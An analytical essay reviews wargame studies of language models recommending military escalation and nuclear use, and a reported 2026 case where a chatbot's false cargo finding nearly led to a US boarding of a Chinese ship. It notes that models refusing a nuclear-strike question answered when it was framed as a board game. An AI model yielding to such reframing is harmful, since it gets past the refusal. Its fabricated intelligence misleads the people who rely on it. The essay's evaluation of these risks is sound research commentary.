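Researchers have tested large language models in simulated crises since 2024. The results are mixed and reveal almost nothing about blockades. In one set of games, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons without a deadline but used them in every game with one. The studies give good evidence that a model's readiness to recommend force depends on how researchers set up the question. They give much less evidence on whether a model would recommend force sooner than experienced officials would, because few of them put people in the same crisis.

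### The first tests

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested language models by having them run invented countries against one another. Most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a game ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes safeguards hard to design.

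In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire instead of a wargame. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They wrote 400 scenarios and swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. In a quarter of the scenarios, the question was whether a state should escalate a dispute.

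The study by Jensen and colleagues is the only one here that treats blockade as a separate category. They took four kinds of forceful action from a standard dataset of disputes between states: attack, blockade, clash and declaration of war. All four count as uses of force and rank above threats, shows of force and cyber operations. Some questions included a milder action of this kind as a middle option, while others offered only a choice between escalating and not escalating.

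The seven models differed widely. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These headline findings combine all forms of escalation, so they don't show whether the more forceful models favoured blockades in particular. A model that always chose a blockade would score the same as one that always declared war. The models are also several generations old.

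### What models did when threatened

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed account of models threatening each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions didn't include a blockade, and ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, exercises and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

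Threats seldom made the opponent back down. Payne looked at what followed 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranges from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to striking cities. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of these moves, and after only 18 per cent of those that involved firing a nuclear weapon. Opponents usually escalated in response.

Even the opponents that de-escalated conceded nothing. Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, the mildest a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model chose a concession in any game. The closest models came to complying was to order all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their choices. The few threats that deterred an opponent came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

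The rules of the game partly explain this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Backing down therefore lost territory, and nothing rewarded a side for conceding. By contrast, a blockaded government can hope that the warships will leave if it complies. The briefings gave further reasons to escalate. One warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another that defeat meant the end of the country's political system. The scoring also discounted a threat to destroy cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so carrying out a small strike could score higher than threatening a large one.

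Payne suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but unable to capitulate, or that they see any concession as ruining their reputation. The models may also have just been playing to win. The games don't show which explanation is right, and only the first two would give a navy reason to expect the same behaviour outside the game.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In games without a deadline, it lost to both rivals every time and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, some of them about national survival, so time pressure alone may not explain the effect. Still, a government that tested a model only on open-ended questions would not know how it behaves under a deadline,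 such as when drafting an ultimatum.

GPT-5.2's restraint in the longer games did not help it, because opponents came to expect it and pushed harder. Belief in each other's threats did not always prevent escalation either. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side judged the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 judged each other just as credible and did not go beyond nuclear signalling in forty turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the contrast is only suggestive.

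Payne's rules also included accidents. A move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it knew that this was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes on its last turn and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited", but the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice through accidents, so staff who looked only at what the model recommended would have missed the danger both times.

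### Pressure on an ally

A blockade is often aimed at a weaker state, and its success depends on how third countries react. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer to that situation than Payne's study does. Adl and Williams had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Each game lasted five rounds, and players chose from eight actions, none of which was a blockade. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. The other four were making an offer, appealing to an institution, appealing to values and conceding.

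In the English-language games, players escalated in 10.7 per cent of their moves when the prompt described the dispute neutrally. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, but was 10.9 per cent when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. On a broader index that also counted lies and violations of norms, scores for all eight models rose under the coercive acquisition prompt, only slightly for Claude Opus 4.7 but sharply for Kimi K2.6.

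These rates combine all six roles. If Denmark sends ships to Greenland in response to an American threat, that raises the score just as the threat does. Some of the increase may therefore come from targets resisting, which isn't the same fault as an adviser urging its own government to coerce.

A more serious problem is that the figures above include mock runs, in which a stand-in program produced the moves instead of a model. Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English games as mock runs and another 70 as uncertain, together 15 per cent of the sample. Excluding these games could change the size of the effect.

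Adl and Williams's most striking claim is even weaker. They report that 58 games ended with the United States getting what it wanted peacefully, and that only three of the eight models ever achieved this. But 49 of those games were in Danish or Chinese, and Adl and Williams don't classify any game in either language as real. Choosing an AI adviser on that basis would be a mistake.

### Models and people in the same crisis

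*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. They also poorly represented how different kinds of opponent would behave. The study is the most direct evidence that AI advisers favour force more than experienced people do, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

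*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and less experienced people. Groups of graduate students at American universities had already played four exercises, on Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Solopova and colleagues gave six models the same background reading and menus of actions. In each round, a player picked one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each government or organisation. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

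In the first round, the rate at which the models picked the same action as the students ranged from 25 per cent for Grok to 54 per cent for Gemini. In the second, it fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Playing the American government in the Taiwan exercise, the students and ChatGPT both began with sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party. Gemini instead cut semiconductor exports to China by 10 per cent, and Grok cut them by half.

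Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe, ending up somewhere in the middle of the range. On this evidence, both models and students escalate as a crisis goes on, and models differ in how far they go.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the instructors rated each action's severity, which isn't the same as force. The American menu for Taiwan rates both military operations against China and lifting all trade restrictions on Chinese goods as high, so a model that made a sweeping concession would have scored as severe. Second, the students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas each model had to write both rounds for all the governments in a single answer. Agreement may have collapsed in the second round because the models didn't have the results of the first.

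The list of American options ranges from a telephone call to military operations and doesn't include a blockade. Solopova and colleagues don't report blockades separately for any government.

Across all six models, the most common theme in the explanations for their choices was stability and avoiding escalation, which was the main theme in roughly a third of them. Cooperation with allies also came up regularly. These themes persisted even as the choices became more severe, so an officer who skims a recommendation for its tone could miss how forceful the action is.

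### The same question, different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when asked the same question again. A staff officer usually asks only once. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, with the answer options shuffled every time, producing about 380,000 responses. Half of the 151 basic scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. There is no separate category for a blockade.

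A model's five runs all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, some runs recommended a nuclear threat or strike and others something milder. On 11 per cent, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others no escalation. DeepSeek was the least consistent. Its runs all agreed on a quarter of the prompts, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A staff that asked DeepSeek only once might therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat when another run would have recommended something else.

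A model that answers consistently isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72 per cent of prompts, far more than any other model. It recommended no escalation more often than the other models did (58 per cent of responses), but it also recommended nuclear use more often (1.9 per cent).

Changing the country's name in otherwise identical situations made a large difference. Averaged across the eight models, 31 per cent of responses chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may be reasonable. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some responses cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias.

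The pattern still matters to a government that uses a model to simulate an adversary. The model would simulate a more aggressive North Korea than Israel even if both had the same forces and the same grievance. Planners might then blockade a country that would have negotiated, or hold back for fear of a response predicted more from the country's name than from its situation.

The later result also seems to differ from the 2025 benchmark, in which models tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier test counted conventional attacks and blockades, the later figure counts only nuclear options, and the models are different. A finding about which countries an AI favours in one test can't be assumed to hold in the other.

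Wording had a smaller effect in the nuclear benchmark than in the Greenland game. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying the state's survival was at stake and another saying some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share didn't change significantly for the other five.

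Changing the language can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) wrote a game in which launching a nuclear weapon always wins. The model advises a country called Alpha, whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. The prompt says Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. The model chooses only the tenth move, after nine rounds of rising pressure. Touchent ran each of nine models 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

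When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, Sonnet launched nearly every time in both languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, in 13 per cent of runs compared with 53 per cent in English. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

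Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from that of the prompt. When Alpha was ahead and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Without the instruction to reason at length in English, the rate was 40 per cent, so asking a model to think harder doesn't always make it more careful.

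In the English runs with Alpha ahead, Claude Sonnet launched less often when its reasoning used moral language. It launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 runs without such words. Touchent chose the list of words after reading the outputs, so this pattern is a lead to follow up and doesn't show that the words caused the restraint.

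When Touchent asked nine models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular, but all nine answered when Touchent presented the question as a move in a board game. Military planners routinely describe their work as games and exercises, so they could bypass a refusal unintentionally.

### Evidence of restraint

Much of the evidence suggests that AI advisers do not favour force. Each of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, nearly every response was no. When they asked how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, no model chose the most forceful option more than about 9 per cent of the time. In the Greenland game, players cooperated in 87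 per cent of moves under the neutral wording, though the same doubts about the mock games apply.

Payne's 2025 studies found much less aggression than the 2026 nuclear games. In one study, models almost never chose to escalate. In another, recounted in the 2026 paper, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, while Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents. The nuclear games therefore don't show how language models behave in general, even within Payne's own research.

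It may also be fairly easy to make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame by making two simple, non-technical changes to its design. They conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. The legal wording in the Greenland game and the Japanese reasoning in Touchent's also suggest that small changes can make a model much less forceful. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a sentence in the prompt could also make a model more forceful, and the person who wrote it may not know.

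The study closest to the daily work of a blockade is a simulation that researchers at the China Coast Guard Academy reported in August 2026. In it, an AI system judged ships' intentions better than fixed rules did and reduced the use of weapons. There is less reason to fire on a ship when the system recognises that its captain is confused. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this is prediction, which is a different task from advising a cabinet.

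The study has limits. The people who build a simulation decide what each ship intends, so they can mark the system's guesses right or wrong, whereas a crew at sea may never learn the answer. The study also compared the system with fixed rules, which are easier to beat than an experienced boarding officer. And a navy would want to know how many ships that meant to run the blockade got through, since a system can always use fewer weapons by letting more ships pass. Still, unlike the nuclear games, the study suggests that AI could reduce violence in an interception, even if a chatbot ashore gives poor advice about whether to start the blockade.

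### Why the results conflict

GPT-5.2 took part in four of these studies, which makes it possible to hold the model roughly constant and see what else changed.

| Test | What the model had to achieve | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Gain territory, with more turns to come | Used nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Hold more territory when time ran out | Used nuclear weapons in every game |
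| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear benchmark | Recommend one of five answers, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Solopova and colleagues, first round as the United States over Taiwan | Choose from a menu, with no score | Sanctioned party members and arranged a phone call |
| Touchent, English prompts | Win the final round, which a launch guaranteed | Launched in all runs |

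The rules explain much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 was most violent where violence won the game, and mild where nothing depended on its answer. A real blockade has no score, so a planner has to tell the model what the government wants. An instruction to "secure compliance within two weeks" sets both a goal and a deadline. Putting "avoid a clash with neutral ships" first would change the problem the model has to solve.

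The results also depend on which options a test offers. A model that answered the nuclear benchmark at random would choose a nuclear threat or strike 40 per cent of the time, because two of the five answers are nuclear. The eight models chose them 8 to 23 per cent of the time. A model that moved at random on Payne's ladder would make a concession on about one turn in four, but the three models never made any. By this crude standard, models avoided nuclear weapons in one test and concessions in the other, a difference that would be hidden by reporting only how often they "escalated".

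Fixed menus also leave out combinations of options. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra answer. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and in 28 of 72 on other subjects. When they did, they usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, for instance by backing diplomacy with pressure. Quarantines are measures of this kind, and most of the menus do not include them.

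A blockade's position in a list of options could affect how often models choose it. The 2025 benchmark puts it at the top with war. A planner might put it in the middle, between a protest and an air strike, and models may favour middle options. When Jensen and colleagues asked about another state's nuclear programme, every model gave the intermediate answer in most of its responses. In one of those scenarios, the intermediate answer was covert sabotage, which is still an aggressive act. If models treat a blockade as a compromise, they could recommend it often while seeming moderate. None of these studies tested this, which seems to me the most important gap for anyone who wants to use such models at sea.

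Models still differ, and a model's maker or country of origin is a poor guide to its advice. GLM and ERNIE are both Chinese, but GLM recommended nuclear options almost three times as often on identical questions. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's English runs unless Alpha was losing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, launched in 93 per cent of runs when the sides were level. A model's record in a related field is also a poor guide. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation in the nuclear benchmark, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

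### From a game to a real staff

Payne's and Touchent's games show that a model may recommend extreme force despite its safety training. But researchers can't use a game to estimate how often this would happen in a headquarters, because the rate depends on rules and prompts that the headquarters would write for itself. Jensen and colleagues similarly caution that a system in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the bare model they tested in their benchmark.

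Payne, Adl and Williams, and Solopova and colleagues had models make decisions for a government rather than advise it. In the nuclear benchmark and Touchent's game, the model gave advice, but nobody received it. A real recommendation goes to people who can question it, ignore it or ask for another. They may soften a reckless proposal, or take it as permission for something they already wanted to do. Wargames in which people command machines address a different part of the problem, how fast a confrontation grows once forces meet.

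Before relying on a model's advice about a blockade, a staff could test the model with some of the researchers' methods. It could ask the same question many times to see how much the answers vary, change the country's name, and remove the deadline. It could also list waiting, a quarantine and a full blockade as separate options. If the recommendation changes when only the name or the order of the options has changed, the staff has learned more about the model than about the crisis.

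To test coercive advice properly, researchers would have to ask naval officers and diplomats the same questions as the models and report the results for blockades separately. They would also have to test how the operation ends. No model made a concession in Payne's games, so the games could not show whether a model would stop the harm in return for one.

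## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Outside the wargames, people do act on a model's answers. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Officials found the mistake just before the operation was due to begin.

### How a false report nearly led to a boarding

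Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026. Their sources were four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Two trade publications, Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, retell CNN's account in enough detail to reconstruct the sequence:

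1. An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other transmissions. It concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst didn't notice that this was wrong, and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
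4. The report circulated within the military. Commanders treated it as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship. A boarding team got ready and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.
6. The military called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

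According to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item or invented one. CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, as Feng notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times.

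The US military has not publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't answer CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command didn't immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who lead the Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" but cites public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

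The AI in this case answered a question about cargo, which puts it at the lowest of the four levels of authority, where a system only advises. It gave no order, and CNN's account doesn't suggest that it recommended a boarding. People wrote the report, planned the interception and launched the aircraft. The error arose while the military was sorting ships, and by the time it reached the commanders, it looked like an established fact about one of the ships.

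### Did oversight work?

One interpretation is that human approval did catch the mistake. People had to approve the boarding, somebody checked the evidence before it took place, and nobody boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive concludes that because officials caught the mistake in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources". A system with authority to dispatch the boarding party by itself would not have left that pause for a check. On this interpretation, the episode supports requiring a person's approval before a finding is acted on.

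The incident can also be read as a near failure of oversight. The analyst was best placed to catch the error, being the only person who knew that the central claim came from a chatbot, but passed it on. Everyone who handled the report afterwards saw a document in the usual format. Several people may have approved some part of the preparations, but if they all relied on the same report, their approvals amounted to one check. The check that worked came when aircraft were already flying, and a boarding could have started a confrontation with China.

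The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations command analyst with finding the error, which would suggest that the analysts' own checks had worked, if belatedly. CNN's original story credits officials who dug into a report that an analyst had put together, which means that the first line of review failed and a later one succeeded.

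Whether human approval would catch another error also depends on why the officials looked again, which neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains. If the military traces the evidence behind every boarding to its origin before the team leaves, the check was routine and would probably catch the next error too. But the officials may have caught this one by luck, because someone happened to find the claim odd.

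A single success can't show how often review works. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, but didn't say how many had been caught by people and how many had been missed. Missed errors may also be hard to recognise. A boarding team that finds machine parts where it expected weapons will probably blame bad intelligence, and if the report doesn't mention AI, nobody will count the case as an AI failure. The senators asked investigators to find out whether there had been other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting that the public hadn't heard about. The answer would be better evidence of how reliable human approval is than further detail about this ship.

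### Why people pass on a machine's errors

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong recommendations, or to overlook something because the machine didn't point it out. In a blockade, the first mistake sends a boarding party to an innocent ship and the second lets a smuggler through.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested the tendency with a task that resembles sorting ships. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first identification, and some then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

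People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to taking its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how the AI system was described also affected how readily people followed its suggestion. These results are the main experimental support for Horowitz's view that armed forces are most likely to trust a new system too much soon after they adopt it.

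The finding is worrying for a military that is introducing chatbots quickly. Many users of the Pentagon's chatbot portal presumably know how to use a chatbot but not enough to anticipate its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn found the bias in people with this level of knowledge. A short introductory course could even bring a sceptical officer to that level.

The experiment is a limited guide to how naval officers would behave, because the participants were members of the public and their wrong answers had no military consequences. Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the advice people saw but not their knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how they take advice. The study shows which people are more inclined to follow a machine, but not how often a trained watch officer would fail to recognize a false alarm.

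Older aviation experiments come closer to the officer's situation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, with or without a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without one. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, most students did it anyway, although the researchers had told them the instruments were always correct.

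Professional training doesn't reliably prevent people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator test in which an automated system falsely reported an engine fire to airline pilots while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who encountered the false report shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A commander who asks a reviewing officer whether anything else supports the machine's finding may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

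Workload and routine, as well as character, affect how many of a machine's mistakes people catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated engine monitor at the same time. The volunteers noticed about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when the researchers kept changing its reliability. When watching the monitor was their only task, people caught nearly all of the failures. The study dates from 1993 and did not involve language models, but an officer who approves interceptions while running a ship's operations room is in much the same position as the volunteers who had three tasks.

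Automation bias explains the analyst's mistake in the Chinese ship case better than it explains the commanders'. The analyst knew the answer came from a chatbot and trusted it, but the commanders read a conventional report and had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. They trusted an institution, as commanders have to every day. Teaching them about automation bias would have achieved little unless they could also see from the report that AI had produced its main finding.

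### Checking at speed

Two days before CNN published its story, witnesses warned Congress about the same problem in strikes on land. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their argument that requiring human approval may not keep people in control, because AI now does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves less time to intervene. The witnesses didn't confine this concern to weapons that select and attack targets on their own, since a person who approves every strike can still do so faster than anyone can check the targets.

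A strike central to this debate hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a letter from a group of senators published in July by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The letter cites press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site no longer appeared to be a naval facility. The strike evidently went ahead despite that note. The military's investigators submitted their findings in April, and senior officials were still reviewing them three months later.

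Whether AI caused the error is in dispute. The letter from Warner, Reed and Coons cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that people were responsible. Military Times recounts that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. If so, the intelligence was outdated regardless of what software processed it.

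The dispute matters less than it might seem for judging the value of human approval, because on either account a chain of people failed to catch an out-of-date description before a missile launch. An officer looking at a current map would see nothing wrong with an old label on one building. The same could happen at sea if a tanker changed owners last month and the register still listed the old one. The ship on the screen would match the register, so an officer comparing the two would confirm the error.

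Jack Shanahan, the retired general quoted above on nuclear launch, ran the Pentagon project from which Maven grew. He rejects blaming the tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he told the Los Angeles Times there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But Shanahan also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, the US military gave its targeting staff much faster tools after letting the skills needed to check those tools decline.

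People also make such mistakes without any AI. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. A data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening, and the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites the "expectation and false belief" that the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. Because the people giving approval were wrong about the condition of their own equipment, the case weakens any argument that removing AI would make approval dependable. It also suggests that software could help by prominently showing the officer which of the systems behind a label have stopped working.

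### An invented example: screening 2,000 ships

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms, and catching them then depends almost entirely on the people who review the alarms. In a hypothetical example, a navy enforcing a weapons quarantine screens 2,000 ships, 5 of which are carrying contraband. Its system detects 90 per cent of the ships with contraband and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

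The system flags an average of 4.5 of the 5 guilty ships and about 40 of the 1,995 innocent ones. The officers who review the results therefore see about 44 flagged ships, and only about one in ten has contraband on board. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the system labels 98 per cent of ships correctly. Most of the flags are false because innocent ships are so common that even a 2 per cent error rate among them produces far more flags than the guilty ships do.

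The number of wrongful boardings then depends on how many of the mistaken flags the reviewers catch. The last column assumes that the reviewers never release a ship that is carrying contraband.

| Review | Wrongful boardings | Share of boardings that find contraband |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of false flags | 28 | 14% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of false flags | 8 | 36% |
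| Two independent reviews, each catching 80% | 2 | 74% |

A person approves every boarding in the last three arrangements, so an official could describe them all in the same words. Yet replacing a weak review with a good one spares 20 innocent crews from armed boarding parties. The catch rates of 30 and 80 per cent are also invented, but they are close to the rates at which volunteers in Parasuraman and colleagues' study caught failures under different conditions.

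The last row assumes that the two reviews are independent. If the second reviewer reads only the first reviewer's summary, or consults the same faulty database, the second review catches few of the errors the first one missed, and the number of wrongful boardings stays near 8. This was the weakness in the Chinese ship case, where each reader of the report added an approval but no evidence.

Reviewers can also reject too many flags. An officer who rejects every flag will catch all of the false ones but let every weapons shipment through. Officers who find that nine out of ten flags are false may gradually stop taking them seriously. A navy that judges its reviewers only by wrongful boardings would reward this, so it also needs to know how many ships carrying weapons they release.

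The time available to review each flag also depends on the pace of traffic. If the 2,000 ships pass over a month, reviewers receive one or two flags a day and can make enquiries about each. If they all pass in one day, an officer who spends an entire eight-hour shift on the flags has about 11 minutes for each.

A flag is less likely to be correct when the cargo is rarer. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear weapons components and the system's error rates stay the same. Then only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct. The analyst in the real case may have had a good reason to suspect that particular ship, which would raise the odds considerably, and nobody has published error rates for the chatbot. But because such cargo is so rare, a reviewer should ask for more evidence than usual before accepting that a given merchant ship is carrying it. The seriousness of the claim instead puts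 pressure on a military to act quickly.

### What makes a review real

A blockade usually leaves time for human review, but a navy can use that time only if the review comes before the preparations. Once aircraft are in the air and a boarding team is waiting, an officer who asks for two more hours delays the operation, and the ship may be nearing a port where nobody can board it. Verifying the claim about the cargo before the report left the analyst's office would not have delayed anything. Shen Yi of Fudan University, whom Feng interviewed, worries that speed will take precedence over verification, and in this case the order of the steps would have mattered as much as their speed.

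The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine. Rereading the chatbot's answer shows only whether it is coherent, and language models are good at writing coherently. To check a suspect cargo, the reviewer could read the original manifest, contact the port where the ship loaded, or compare the ship's declared weight with its draught (how deep it sits in the water). A second analyst could work from the raw material without first seeing the machine's conclusion, which would protect against the false memories that affected Mosier's pilots. A second chatbot is a weaker check because it may share the first one's weaknesses and would probably read the same documents.

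Intelligence reports should mark each claim that a model produced and name the document behind it, so that a commander could see that the case for boarding a ship rested on one sentence from a chatbot. This is more achievable than what the senators want, which is standards that ensure no report contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human errors. A general notice that the author used AI would help much less, because it would soon appear on nearly every report and readers would learn to skip it. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a label might increase some readers' trust, so readers need to know what kinds of mistake to look for.

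None of this helps if the reviewer can't refuse. An officer who wrongly blocks a boarding is personally on record as having let nuclear components through, but shares the blame for approving a mistaken one with the analyst, the software and everyone else who signed. Approving is therefore safer for the officer, even when the evidence is thin. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has added to the pressure by promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and a slow verification step can easily look like such a barrier. Commanders can counter this pressure by treating a refusal for lack of evidence as routine, needing no special defence. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding officers to account for accuracy would mean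 examining their approvals as closely as their refusals.

CNN reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, follow-up reports on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. Mandatory verification alone would change little, since an officer can satisfy it with a glance. The reports and investigations could be more useful because they would begin to show how often review fails, but they would cover only errors that somebody had noticed.

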